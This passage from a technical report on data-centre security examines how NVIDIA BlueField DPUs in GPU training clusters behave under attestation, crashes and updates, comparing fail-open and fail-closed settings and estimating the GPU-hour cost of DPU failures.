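- The report may come from a different card. An attacker could forward the verifier's request to a genuine BlueField elsewhere, unless the operator has recorded which card belongs in which server.

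Attestation is most useful for finding cards that missed an update and for detecting altered firmware. Restarting cards often and collecting fresh reports can remove an attacker whose code exists only in memory, but each restart interrupts the server's network.

### Failing open and failing closed

A DPU can also stop enforcing the rules when it crashes or during an update. If it fails closed, the host loses network access until the DPU recovers. If it fails open, traffic continues without the operator's rules being enforced.

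A BlueField in DPU mode blocks the host's traffic until the virtual switch loads and then, by NVIDIA's default, allows all of it until the operator's rules arrive. During that gap, an attacker could send 1 TB in 20 seconds at 400 Gb/s. Open vSwitch's "secure" mode, which NVIDIA's zero-trust deployment uses, avoids this gap. In the alternative, "standalone" mode, Open vSwitch starts forwarding traffic on its own if it loses its connection to its controller.

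Known issues in NVIDIA's software show failures in both directions:

- **Closed:** On BlueField-2, the host may load its network driver before the Arm cores have started. NVIDIA explains that the interface then stays down until someone reloads the driver.
- **Closed:** A missing or corrupt certificate can stop the DPU from booting. NVIDIA's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide* recommends preparing a recovery image in advance, so that administrators can restore the certificate without turning secure boot off.
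- **Open:** The card's UEFI firmware may fail to get a network address from the BMC. According to NVIDIA, it then skips Redfish and ignores any configuration changes waiting there. An operator who had just tightened a boot setting might believe the change was active.

Failing closed is expensive for training because most large jobs need every server at every step. Suppose a job runs on 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each and saves a checkpoint every hour. One DPU fails, cuts off its server, and needs the 22 minutes that reinstallation took in NVIDIA's example. On average, the job also loses the 30 minutes of work since its last checkpoint:

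8,000 GPUs × 52 ÷ 60 hours = about 6,900 GPU-hours

If each DPU failed this way once in five years, a fleet of 1,000 would have a failure every 44 hours, and the job would lose about 2% of its time. Spare servers would reduce the loss, because the job could restart without waiting for the repair.

Planned updates lose less GPU time. The operator can save a checkpoint, update all the DPUs at once and resume, which loses about 2,900 GPU-hours if it takes 22 minutes. Updating the cards one by one during the job would interrupt it up to 1,000 times. Operators therefore have a reason to postpone security updates until a run ends, which could leave a flaw such as CVE-2026-65094 unpatched for weeks.

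These figures assume that a DPU failure stops the GPU traffic. In a Hopper or Blackwell server with its DPU on the north-south side, the GPUs can keep exchanging data over the ConnectX cards. The job stops only when it needs new training data or has to save a checkpoint, unless the server also depends on the DPU for its boot disk.

An operator can choose different failure settings for different traffic. Internet connections should fail closed, because a training job rarely needs them and even a short gap in enforcement is long enough for someone to steal a model. For storage and GPU traffic, the embedded switch could keep applying the last approved rules while the Arm cores restart. Whether those rules survive depends on the type of failure and how the software installed them, so the operator should crash a test card under load and check which packets still get through.
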